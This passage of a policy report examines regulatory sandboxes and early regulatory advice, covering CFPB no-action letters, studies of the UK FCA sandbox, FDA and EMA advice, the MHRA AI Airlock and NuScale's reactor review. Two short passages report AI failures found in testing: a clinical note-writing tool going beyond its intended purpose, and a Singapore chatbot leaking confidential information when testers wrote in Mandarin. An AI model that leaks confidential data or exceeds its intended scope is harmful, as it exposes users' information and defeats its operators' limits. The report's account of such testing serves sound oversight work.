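The CFPB has changed its policy on no-action letters several times. It designed its 2016 policy to produce few letters, then loosened it in 2019 because it no longer considered that an adequate response to the amount of innovation in the market. In 2022 it let the new policy expire, along with a related sandbox policy. According to ICBA (2022), an association of community banks that had supported both, the CFPB said the policies had failed to advance their stated aim and fell short on transparency and public participation.

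In 2022, the CFPB also ended its relief for Payactiv, a company that gives workers access to their wages before payday. The year before, 96 organisations and individuals had criticised the approval and urged the agency to regulate such products as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2022).

The CFPB announced a third policy in January 2025. It complained that some firms had negotiated the terms of a letter and then materially changed their product (CFPB, 2025). Under the new policy, a letter would end automatically if the product no longer matched its description, unless the firm obtained an amended letter.

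This policy lasted about four months. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025 along with many other guidance documents, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). This is the latest confirmed position, so a lender that wants a letter in late 2026 has no confirmed policy to apply under. These reversals are a problem for firms because developing a product can take longer than a policy lasts.

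### State sandboxes in the United States

Arizona created the first US state fintech sandbox in 2018, and Wyoming, Utah and Nevada were among the states that followed. These schemes let a firm try a product for a limited time without the state licence it would normally need, and usually cap the number of customers. They resemble Australia's licence exemption more than the FCA's sandbox.

Few firms have used state sandboxes, largely because a state can waive only its own rules. If Upstart had joined Arizona's sandbox, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still have applied to every loan, and the firm would have had to follow other states' laws to lend to their residents. Relief from one state's licensing rules rarely helps an online business much if it wants customers across the country. Utah has since extended the approach to AI products, where the same limit applies.

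### Whether relief starts a race to weaken protection

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that sandboxes and similar relief encourage regulators to compete for firms by lowering consumer protection. A state that relaxes its rules may gain jobs and a reputation for welcoming new companies. Regulators in neighbouring states may then relax their own rules for fear of losing firms, even if they do not think the old protections were excessive. The harm falls on consumers, who are usually less organised than the firms that ask for relief.

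Supporters of relief reply that an agency can limit it to one product and one rule, demand data in return and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Upstart's letter included all of these conditions on paper. It also gave the CFPB regular information about a new kind of lending, which the agency might not have received if Upstart had launched its model without seeking relief.

The reply is convincing about how an agency can design a single letter, but it doesn't remove the incentive that worries Allen. An agency that wants to attract firms can still set looser conditions than its rivals. The power to revoke Upstart's letter was also less useful than it looked. The letter ended because the company wanted to leave, and by then its platform was handling more than a million loans a year. Withdrawing relief at that point can't undo existing loans, although it can expose a firm to enforcement.

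Competition among US states has been less damaging than Allen's argument might suggest, mainly because federal law limits what they can waive. A state can waive its own licence to attract a lender, but it can't offer an exemption from the federal ban on discrimination. This limit doesn't apply if a federal agency grants the relief itself, or if no federal rule covers the product.

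## What sandboxes changed for firms, markets and consumers

Most of the evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from the UK and concerns how much money participants raised. Two teams of economists studied the FCA sandbox's first five cohorts, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. One team found that firms raised more capital after entering. The other found that sandbox firms were already larger than similar firms before entry and showed no clear improvement afterwards. Neither team measured effects on customers.

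### The FCA's 90% figure

In 2017 the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort were continuing towards a wider launch. Only 75% of the firms accepted had completed testing, so about two-thirds of the cohort, or roughly 16 of 24 firms, were heading for a launch.

The FCA also reported that at least 40% of firms in the first cohort received investment during or after their tests, according to Mondaq's *FCA's regulatory sandbox lessons learnt*. Euromoney's *More firms looking to replicate FCA sandbox successes* noted that one in three significantly changed their business model before launching more widely.

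None of these figures comes from a comparison with a control group. Firms had to be ready to test before the FCA admitted them, and many would probably have launched anyway. If 85% of such firms reach the market without help, a 90% launch rate means the sandbox added 5 percentage points, but if only half do, it added 40.

A later profile of the FCA sandbox by the ScaleUp Institute, which promotes growing companies, has the same weakness. It reports that 60% of firms made "positive progress" after completing their tests, but recognition from a firm's industry was enough to count as progress.

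### Capital raised after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) tried to supply the missing comparison in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*. They tracked UK fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019 using PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. Of the 118 firms the FCA accepted in the first five cohorts, 56 were start-ups with enough data for the main analysis.

Because the cohorts entered at different times, the study could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Suppose that first-cohort firms raised capital in 6% of quarters before entry and 10% afterwards, while firms still waiting to enter went from 6% to 7% over the same period. The estimated effect would be 3 percentage points, because 1 point of the rise also happened outside the sandbox. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the regression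 is:

log(1 + capital raised) = *β* × (1 if the firm has entered, otherwise 0) + firm effect + quarter effect

The firm effect captures anything permanent about a firm, such as a well-connected founder, and the quarter effect captures events that affect every firm, such as a boom in fintech investment. After accounting for both, *β* measures the change that follows entry.

The study found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or about $700,000. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter also rose by about half. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a shorter account by the same researchers, puts that chance at 9.2%, compared with an average of 6.1%.

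Cornelli and colleagues then compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered, matched on characteristics such as age, industry and location. The results were almost the same. But when they chose the control firms with two other standard matching methods, the increase in capital was only 3% to 6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The 15% is also hard to interpret as an ordinary percentage, because it depends on the unit of measurement. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the study adds 1 to every amount before taking logs. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the outcome rises by 0.69 when the study counts in millions of dollars and by 13.8 when it counts in dollars. Two models designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase. The result for the chance of raising any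 capital doesn't depend on the unit, so it is the more reliable of the two headline results.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the Review of Finance, also found that sandbox firms were significantly more likely than comparable firms to still be in business, and that they patented substantially more. These findings are encouraging, but selection could explain part of them, because the FCA looks for innovative firms with enough resources, which are the firms most likely to patent and survive in any case. Survival is especially hard to study because every firm was in business when it entered the sandbox, so there is no earlier survival rate to compare with.

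### Why investors responded

The sandbox could attract investors in three ways. It might give firms publicity. Investors might also take acceptance as a sign that the FCA has examined the firm and found it promising. Or the case officer's advice might make compliance cheaper and more certain for the firm.

Cornelli and colleagues tested whether investors treat sandbox entry as a sign of quality by looking at firms that are hard to judge. Capital rose by about 11% for firms less than five years old but only about 3% for older ones. The effect was also roughly twice as large for venture capital deals as for other deals, and venture capital investors usually have little track record to judge. Firms attracted more first-time investors, and the share of investors based in the United States rose by about 20 percentage points. The rise in foreign investors as a whole was not statistically significant.

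To test for lower regulatory costs, the researchers compared firms by whether their chief executive had a background in law. Firms whose chief executive had none raised about 19% more after entry, while the others raised only about 9% more, presumably because chief executives with that background need less help from a case officer. Investors' caution may also matter. Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted the FCA as saying that investors can be reluctant to work with fintechs that don't yet have authorisation.

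Funding rose soon after entry, which supports the stamp-of-approval explanation. If investors had slowly discovered that these were good firms, it would have risen gradually. The effect was strongest when measured over only the first two quarters, and it was small and statistically insignificant when the first year was excluded.

The evidence against publicity as an explanation is weaker. The researchers argue that publicity would have helped all firms equally, but they concede in a footnote that it could help small and young firms more. A little-known start-up gains more from appearing on a public list than a firm that investors already follow does.

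When the study added firms that belonged to listed groups, capital rose measurably after sandbox entry only for the small firms. Frontier developers are already well known to investors, so an AI regulator probably couldn't attract them with this kind of endorsement.

### Firms that were larger before they entered

Hellmann and colleagues used a different design to separate the FCA's choice of firms from whatever the sandbox did for them. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen start-up from the same industry that was founded in the same year. The control firms came from Beauhurst, a database of high-growth UK companies. The researchers had annual accounts for 46 sandbox firms and 46 controls, and fundraising data for 38 of each. Their regression, again simplified, is:

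outcome = *α* + *β* × (ever admitted) + *γ* × (after entry) + other characteristics

"Ever admitted" is 1 for sandbox firms, even before entry, and 0 for controls. "After entry" is 1 only for sandbox firms that have entered. *β* measures how sandbox firms already differed from controls before entry, and *γ* measures how much they changed afterward. The raw averages show the same two comparisons before adjustment.

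| Average | Control firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Assets | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | £3.6 million |
| Liabilities | £0.9 million | £3.0 million | £3.5 million |
| Quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

After adjustment, sandbox firms had roughly two-thirds more employees than controls before they entered the sandbox. They also had more liabilities and raised capital more often, but these differences were statistically significant only when the regression left out the "after entry" term. Their assets were no larger. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox selects better companies. The evidence is moderate, since a firm with more staff and liabilities is larger but not necessarily better.

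None of the changes after entry was statistically significant in the matched samples. The researchers also compared firms that had entered the sandbox with those still to enter, and found weak evidence of growth in employee numbers.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that a firm's chance of raising capital in a quarter fell by 0.9 percentage points after it entered the sandbox. But their sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published figures, runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The other study's estimate, a rise of 3 points, is well within that range, so Hellmann and colleagues' failure to find a benefit doesn't show that there is none.

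Several differences in design could still push the estimates apart:

- **Length of follow-up.** Hellmann and colleagues followed firms for up to three years after entry. Cornelli and colleagues' data ended in mid-2019, only a year after the fourth cohort entered. A boost of 6 points that lasted two quarters would average just 1 point over three years.
- **Control firms.** A company can enter the Beauhurst database because it has received an equity investment. Some controls may therefore be there because they raised money during the study, which would make the sandbox firms look worse. Cornelli and colleagues drew their controls from a random sample of about 1,400 fintechs.
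- **Type of firm.** Firms in Hellmann and colleagues' sample raised capital in 15% of quarters, compared with 6% in the other study. Investors who already know a firm well have less need of the FCA's approval.
- **Treatment of firm characteristics.** Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. In such a regression, *β* describes a firm with a value of zero on all of these characteristics, unless the researchers first centre them on their averages. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Cornelli and colleagues' quarter-by-quarter equation leaves these terms out and still shows a peak of 13%.

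The FCA tries to pick the more promising applicants, so simply comparing sandbox firms with outsiders would overstate the sandbox's benefit. Comparing each firm with itself before and after entry removes permanent differences between firms, but not the effects of timing. A firm that applies when it is about to expand will probably be looking for investors too, so its funding would have risen anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding in the year before entry, which makes a gradual build-up unlikely, but a firm could still have entered with plans to raise money the next quarter.

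The best comparison would be with applicants that narrowly missed selection, since they wanted to enter at the same time and were almost as good. Neither study included them, and the FCA names only the firms it accepts.

The sandbox probably helped some young firms raise money sooner. The evidence that it improved their long-run growth is much weaker. Neither study covers the FCA's later year-round scheme, so the effect may be different now.

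### Effects on other firms and other countries

A sandbox might also help firms that never take part. Once the FCA has accepted a new kind of product from one firm, other firms can copy it with more confidence. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of an equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy shares in start-ups. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to use the same method.

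To look for such spillovers, they counted new high-growth companies and companies raising capital in each industry, excluding sandbox firms. For each additional firm that entered the sandbox, its industry had about 9% more new companies two quarters later and about 4% more companies raising capital a year later. Activity in the four quarters before entry had no significant link to entry, so the sandbox is unlikely to have simply drawn firms from industries that were already growing.

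These results are fragile. The researchers tested nine quarters for each outcome, and most showed no significant relationship. The industry categories are also broad. The two most common among sandbox firms were general IT services and computer programming, so many of the new companies may have had nothing to do with finance. The FCA may also have favoured industries it expected to grow.

*Funding for fintechs*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that countries with sandboxes received more fintech investment. Goo and Heo (2020) reached a similar conclusion from nine countries. But a government that wants to attract fintech firms may open a sandbox, cut taxes and speed up licensing at the same time, so it is hard to tell from national totals which policy brought in the money.

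Newer evidence has not settled the matter. Most of the firms that left Australia's sandbox appear to have closed, which looks very different from the UK survival result. But the 2026 review that counted them had no control group either, and Australia's scheme gives firms much less help than the UK's. In the UK, the FCA reports that applications to its innovation services rose by about 89% in 2025/26, to 332. This measures demand for the services and is only weak evidence of whether they work.

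### Consumer harm, stability and compliance

The evidence on safety is very thin. The two UK studies and the FCA's 90% figure don't cover customer losses, complaints, compensation or enforcement action after a firm leaves the sandbox. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. Most first-cohort firms with a restricted licence went on to get a full one, which is the closest thing to a compliance result. It shows that they met the FCA's requirements at that point, but not that they treated customers well afterwards. Australia's data don't help either, because ASIC received no reports from participants.

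Harm would be hard to study even with good records, because serious misconduct is fairly rare. Suppose that 10% of ordinary fintechs seriously mistreat their customers within five years, and that going through a sandbox cuts this to 5%. A study would need about 430 sandbox firms and as many controls to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FCA has admitted only about 200 firms in ten years. Researchers could learn more from data on individual customers, such as how many complained or lost money. The FCA could require firms to report this data after they leave the sandbox.

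The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that supporters of AI sandboxes nevertheless cite the UK funding results as evidence that the model works. It also quotes critics who reply that a sandbox can make firms appear legitimate without addressing wider risks. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* raises the related concern that consumers and investors may find it harder to tell reliable products from those that merely have government support. The evidence for a stamp of approval makes both objections more serious, because if professional investors treat acceptance as a sign of quality, ordinary customers may do the same.

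Funding is poor evidence of safety because investors care mainly about whether a firm will make money. They have reason to avoid products that would bring fines or lawsuits, but less reason to worry about harm that nobody traces back to the firm. Much of the extra capital also arrived within two quarters of entry, when a typical six-month test had barely finished and the exit report was not yet due, so investors were responding largely to the FCA's decision to admit the firm. The exposure cap ends with the test, and a firm with more capital can then sell a harmful product to more people.

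## Advice before approval for medicines, medical devices and nuclear reactors

A company can't sell a new medicine or build a new type of nuclear reactor until a regulator approves it. The regulator's early advice usually isn't binding, but developers take it seriously because the same organisation often makes the final decision. A drug company that ignores the advice still has to go back to that regulator for approval, whereas Upstart could give up its no-action letter and carry on lending.

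### An FDA meeting before human trials

Suppose a company called Tarn has a tablet that slows kidney disease in animals and wants to test it on people in the United States. It must first submit an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Tarn may start its trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial.

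Before submitting the IND, Tarn can request a pre-IND meeting. The FDA has to reply within 21 days and should schedule the meeting within 60 days of the request, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017). Tarn sends specific questions, such as whether its animal studies lasted long enough to support a four-week trial and whether its starting dose is low enough. It also sends a package of background material. FDA staff have told companies that study summaries are enough for this package, as long as they include some figures.

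Under FDA guidance on formal meetings, the agency also sends its preliminary answers beforehand, so Tarn can use the meeting for points that are still unclear. The guidance also covers minutes, which give both sides a record to refer to when the IND arrives. The minutes don't guarantee that the trial can go ahead, because new data may reveal a risk that nobody knew about at the meeting.

The FDA finalised this guidance in August 2026. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2026) lists five types of meeting, which differ in purpose and urgency. For example, a company whose trial is on hold for safety reasons should get a reply to its meeting request within 14 days.

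The FDA can also skip the meeting and answer only in writing. BIO (2025), the US biotechnology trade association, traces this format to the fifth of the agreements that set the fees drug companies pay the FDA and the service they get in return. Written answers save staff time but make it harder for a company to ask follow-up questions. RAPS reports that under the proposed eighth agreement, companies could request a face-to-face pre-IND meeting, and if the FDA refused, it would have to explain why a written response was enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) adds that a third party would assess these changes.

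### Scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency

Tarn will later need a large trial to show that its tablet works. In the EU it can discuss the trial's design with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which offers scientific advice for a fee at any stage of development. Companies generally use the procedure for matters that existing guidance doesn't clearly cover, according to *Regulatory pathways and guidelines for nanotechnology-enabled health products*. National authorities, not the EMA, authorise the trial itself.

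Tarn might ask about three parts of its design:

- the primary endpoint, which is the main result the trial measures, such as how quickly patients lose kidney function
- the comparator, which could be a placebo or an existing drug
- the statistical method for deciding whether the tablet worked

A specialist working party recommends an answer, and the EMA's committee for human medicines issues it in writing. Patient representatives join the discussion once the product reaches human trials, as *Can regulators have a role in facilitating the development of new medicines* describes. The same committee later recommends whether the EU should authorise the medicine. Tarn does not have to follow the advice. Even if it does, the committee may reject the medicine, for example because the trial found too many side effects.

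### Whether following the advice leads to approval

Researchers studied how companies fared in two sets of applications to the EMA, judging afterwards whether each company had followed the advice on its endpoint, comparator and statistics. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015) provides the figures for the later period. The counts for the earlier period are calculated from published odds ratios.

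| Company's use of advice | Approved, 2004–2007 | Approved, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 38 of 39 (97%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Took no relevant advice | 93 of 129 (72%) | 62 of 89 (70%) |

*Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* gives approval rates for the later period of 85% for companies that followed the advice they received and 41% for those that didn't. Another 25 companies took advice in that period, but the researchers couldn't judge whether they had followed it. The 41% appears to leave out one company that dropped an endpoint the EMA had accepted and still won approval.

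Companies that followed the advice won approval far more often than those that didn't, but much of this gap may reflect other differences between the companies. In 2004–2007, 84% of large companies that received advice followed it, compared with 25% of small ones. Large companies were also more likely to win approval, perhaps because they had more money and experience. Following the advice still predicted approval after the researchers accounted for company size, but they could not account for some differences, such as the quality of a company's staff.

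The EMA's objections during its reviews also suggest a selection problem. In 2008–2012, companies that followed the advice received 5.2 major objections on average, compared with 9.6 for those that didn't. More than half of this difference came from objections about manufacturing quality and pre-clinical studies. Choosing a better endpoint for a human trial can't fix a manufacturing problem, so the companies that followed the advice were probably more careful overall.

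Comparing companies that took advice with those that took none avoids this problem, and the difference almost disappears. In 2008–2012, the EMA approved 74% of applications from companies that took advice and 70% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier period showed no measurable difference either.

But this comparison could understate the benefit, because companies with unusual products have more reason to seek advice. Among the cancer medicines in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 78 applicants took advice and 18 did not. Most of the 18 had products that weren't new in their class, so they could copy the trials of earlier drugs. If advice brings difficult applications up to the average success rate, it is useful even though applicants with and without advice appear to succeed equally often.

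Hofer and colleagues found that the EMA considered 79 of 118 proposed trial designs unacceptable. Fifty companies then changed their designs, and 86% of them won approval, about the same as the companies whose designs were acceptable from the start (84%). Of the 29 that kept an unacceptable design, only 41% won approval. The companies chose whether to change, and some may have lacked the money for a better trial, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the advice.

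Advice probably helps companies avoid trials that can't answer the committee's questions, but nobody has measured how much. It may also shorten the review, which took an average of 367 days for companies that followed the advice and 428 for the others. Mezher (2015) notes in *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval* that EMA staff wrote the 2015 study. An approval rate measures how well companies satisfied the regulator rather than how much patients benefited.

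Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) argues that a public regulator should set standards for trials in detailed, public guidelines instead of giving confidential advice to individual companies. Public guidelines would help every developer equally, but they can't anticipate every new type of product. The EMA could meet part of the objection by publishing the general lessons of its advice once the products are on the market.

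### Q-Submissions for medical devices

Device makers can get early advice from the FDA through a Q-Submission. The most common type, a pre-submission, works much like a pre-IND meeting. The company describes its device and testing plan and asks specific questions. The maker of an app that looks for skin cancer in photographs might ask how many patients its study needs, which skin tones it should include and whether the FDA would accept a dermatologist's diagnosis as the correct answer.

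The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days. If the company also wants a meeting, the two sides normally meet around day 75, after the company has read the feedback. The company then drafts the minutes and the FDA corrects them. The service is free, although device makers pay fees when they apply for approval.

The feedback does not bind the FDA. The agency intends to stand by it if the device and its planned use stay the same, but it can change its advice if new safety information emerges. A company that redesigns its app after receiving feedback may therefore need to ask again. This is a minor inconvenience for a device that changes every few years but a much bigger problem for software updated monthly.

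### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA tried to solve this problem by assessing software companies rather than each of their products. It launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017 with nine participants, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA planned to appraise a company's organisation and then decide whether a particular product needed review before release. If so, the review would be shorter than usual. The company would also monitor how the product performed in real use.

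FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes why this plan failed. The law made it difficult even to run a proper test:

- **Number of companies.** A federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more parties. The FDA limited the pilot to nine.
- **Type of product.** The pilot could formally use only the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Few of the participants' products qualified.
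- **Effect on other companies.** When the FDA approves a De Novo device, it also sets rules for every equivalent device that follows. It could not write rules for the pilot alone, because they would also have applied to competitors whose organisations it had never appraised.
- **Access to information.** The FDA could not require participants to provide more than existing law demanded. They volunteered a lot of extra information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

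The FDA concluded that it needed new legislation. At least one outside expert had warned it of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. A bill to renew medical device fees could have given the FDA authority for a new way of regulating software, but McCarty (2022) reported in *FDA's software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally* that it did not.

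Besides legal authority, another obstacle was that the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision about a product. The FDA did collect 250 possible measures of a company's performance, such as complaints, software defects and how often it had to withdraw an update. FDA reviewers could work with a one-line statement that a company had passed or with a full report, but short summaries left them with more questions than answers.

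The appraisals also could not replace a separate review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers can still build an app that misses cancers on dark skin, and the FDA can find the flaw only by examining the app. An appraisal could shorten the review by covering what a company's products have in common, such as how it tests code. The pilot never showed how much time this would save, because every product still went through the ordinary process.

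Congress did give the FDA a narrower power in December 2022. A device maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again.

### The UK's AI Airlock

In spring 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical devices that use AI. Like the FCA's sandbox, it selects a few firms and assigns each a case manager. But its main purpose is to find out where the rules for devices don't fit AI, and participants gain no approval or exemption. A firm can test its product on a computer or in a hospital, as long as nobody uses the output to treat patients. Some firms only discuss a scenario with experts in a workshop.

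About 40 developers applied for the pilot. The MHRA chose five, and four finished after one became insolvent. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the results included the following:

- AutoMedica tested a tool that answers clinicians' questions by first retrieving passages from national medical guidelines. The tool made up no information in answers to 436 questions, while a model without retrieval did so 23 times.
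- Philips generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports with a language model and used another model to check their quality. The MHRA warned that one model may repeat another's errors instead of catching them.
- Newton's Tree monitored how staff at two hospitals used an AI tool, across 180 reports. At one hospital it found signs that they relied on the tool too much.

These results are useful but limited. Even with no errors in 436 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7%. The MHRA did not examine the firms' data or technical files, or assess whether the products met the legal requirements.

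Phase two of the AI Airlock received 51 applications and tested seven products between April 2025 and March 2026. One was a tool from Tortus that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that the tool went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without guardrails and 20% with them. One guardrail, which blocks attempts to manipulate the tool, worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

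This difference is a strong argument for testing AI products under realistic conditions, though it comes from a single product. The firms also ran all the virtual and real-world tests themselves, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* acknowledges.

Participants valued the open discussion with the regulator, but their most consistent complaint was that it had not yet led to clear guidance. The MHRA recommended that it develop guidance and legal provisions for predetermined change control plans, which UK law does not yet cover. The findings so far are not formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, so firms outside the sandbox can't rely on them. Most higher-risk devices in the UK need a certificate from an approved body, a separate organisation that checks devices against the rules. The MHRA involved these bodies in the Airlock, but a participant still has to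 convince one of them that its device meets the rules.

The third phase opened on 6 October 2026 and focuses on monitoring AI devices after release. The MHRA has £3.6 million for it over three years, so firms can run longer tests. Advisers to the second phase had recommended 6 to 12 months of testing.

### NuScale and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Reactor developers start talking to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) even longer before their first sale than drug companies start talking to the FDA. The NRC encourages this because a safety problem is much cheaper to fix while the reactor is still being designed. NuScale used these talks to prepare its application for a small reactor. The NRC had mostly reviewed plants with one or two large reactors, but NuScale planned a plant with 12 reactor modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity.

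| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008 | NuScale starts pre-application talks |
| 2010 | It still expects to apply in 2012, for a 45-megawatt module |
| 2016 | The NRC completes a review standard for the design, and NuScale applies for certification of a 50-megawatt module |
| 2020 | The NRC approves the design |
| 2023 | The design's certification takes effect, and NuScale applies for approval of a more powerful version |
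| 2025 | The NRC approves the new version |

The main product of the early talks was the review standard. NRC staff normally assess reactors using a general manual, but it did not cover some parts of NuScale's design. NRC's *Pre-Application Information for the NuScale US600 Design* explains that the new standard covered them. The NRC published a draft for public comment in July 2015 and the final version in August 2016, four months before NuScale applied. NuScale therefore knew how staff would examine its design, but not whether they would approve it.

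NuScale paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of professional staff time in the talks, or roughly $260 an hour, according to *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. That was a small part of the more than $500 million the company said it had spent preparing its application, as reported in Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. World Nuclear News' *NuScale makes history with SMR design application* reports that the application ran to nearly 12,000 pages and that more than 800 people had worked on it over eight years.

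Despite this preparation, the NRC took almost four years to approve the design and longer to certify it, though it had aimed to finish certification within 40 months. The approval left a few technical problems, including the strength of the steam generator tubes, for a later licence application. No similar reactor went through review without early talks, so we can't tell how long this review would have taken without them.

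NuScale also kept raising the planned output of each module, to 60 megawatts in 2018 and 77 in 2020, because a more powerful module would produce cheaper electricity. By the time the 50-megawatt design received its certification, the company was already trying to sell a different version. The certificate, like Upstart's letter, covered only the product the company had described.

The second review went much faster. The NRC planned to finish by July 2025, 24 months after accepting the application, according to Power Magazine's *Two Big Nuclear Regulatory Milestones for Idaho NuScale SMR Project*. It approved the 77-megawatt design two months early. The NRC already knew the basic technology, so it may have learned more from its first full review than from the eight years of early talks.

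A certificate can save future customers a lot of time, because the NRC normally won't reopen an issue it settled during certification. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 2023) criticises this rule because opponents of a particular plant can't raise settled issues when its owner applies for a licence. Developers need some certainty before they spend billions of dollars, but a mistake in the certificate could affect every plant that uses the design.

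In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors. Pre-application talks may become more important because NRC staff will have less time to resolve unfamiliar problems once an application arrives.

### The UK's Generic Design Assessment

In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. This review, called the Generic Design Assessment, has three steps. The developer and the regulators first agree on the scope and timetable. The regulators then look for fundamental problems that could prevent them from accepting the design, and finally assess the detailed safety case.

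The regulators grade their concerns in writing. They raise a query when they want more information, an observation when they see a possible weakness, and an issue when they find a serious problem that the developer must solve before they can accept the design. The developer pays for the regulators' time, but it can limit its spending on a design with a basic flaw by stopping after the second step, with a published statement of what the regulators found.

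A design that passes all three steps receives formal acceptance, but a company that wants to build it still needs a licence for the site. The French-designed EPR reactor went through an earlier version of the assessment from 2007 to 2012. EDF is now building two EPRs at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Rolls-Royce's small reactor entered the final step in July 2024.

This approach gives a developer earlier and clearer results than NuScale's open-ended talks. It also takes more of the regulators' time, so they can handle only a few designs at once.

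### What the procedures have in common

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and nuclear reactors organise early advice in similar ways. Aviation regulators also work with manufacturers for years before they certify an aircraft.

| Procedure | Who pays for the advice | What the developer receives | Who makes the later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA pre-IND meeting | Industry fees help fund it, with no charge per meeting | Written answers or a meeting with minutes | FDA |
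| EMA scientific advice | The developer, for each request | A written answer | The EU, on the recommendation of the committee that gave the advice |
| FDA Q-Submission | No charge to the developer | Written feedback, sometimes with a meeting | FDA |
| NRC pre-application talks | The developer, by the hour | Feedback and, for NuScale, a new review standard | NRC |
| Generic Design Assessment | The developer | Graded concerns and published findings | The same regulators, when someone applies to build at a site |

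Written questions make the exchange more useful because the developer has to decide what it wants to know. The FDA can't answer "Is our drug safe?" before the trials, but it can say whether a four-week animal study is long enough. The written record also helps when staff leave or the two sides remember a meeting differently. An informal steer from the FCA is also written, but firms usually don't have to produce years of evidence based on it.

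The advice also depends on both sides knowing roughly what evidence counts. Tarn and the EMA can disagree about an endpoint, but they agree that the tablet needs a controlled trial. Pre-Cert lacked such agreement because nobody had established which measures of a software company predicted safe products. More meetings would not have solved that problem without research into those measures.

Fees let regulators hire enough experts to answer companies' questions, but they can be a serious burden for small companies, which were also the least likely to follow the EMA's advice. Regulators could charge small companies less, as the EMA does, and still keep the income from large ones.

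Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse. The NRC held pre-application talks with Oklo, another reactor developer, for several years before the company applied for a licence in 2020. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the reactor's safety systems. Oklo could apply again, but it could not build the reactor in the meantime.

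## What regulators learn from firms, and how closeness can bias them

A regulator that works with a firm before launch learns things it wouldn't find in a written application. It may also come to depend on the firm's experts, or to want the product to succeed. The consequences can be severe, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design flaw contributed to the deaths of 346 people.

### From a test to a rule

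A sandbox test helps other firms only if the regulator records what happened and uses it. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes a Singapore trial in which a chatbot that safely handled questions in English leaked confidential information when testers wrote in Mandarin. If the testers publish that result instead of telling only the chatbot's developer, other developers know to test in every language their customers use. A regulator can then add such tests to its guidance or make them compulsory.

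This process can break down at any stage. ASIC received no reports to learn from, the FCA publishes only general lessons from its exit reports, and the AI Airlock's detailed results have not yet led to clear guidance.

In some cases, rules changed after a trial. In 2019, Japan's national sandbox let companies try electric scooters, which the law then treated as mopeds, on university campuses. Special exemptions later allowed trials on public roads. Japan's parliament created a separate class for slow scooters in 2022, and since July 2023 anyone aged 16 or over has been able to ride one without a licence. Spain's AI supervision agency ran a pilot sandbox for the EU AI Act and used what it learned to write compliance guidance, which it published in December 2025. This was a smaller change, because guidance explains a law without altering it.

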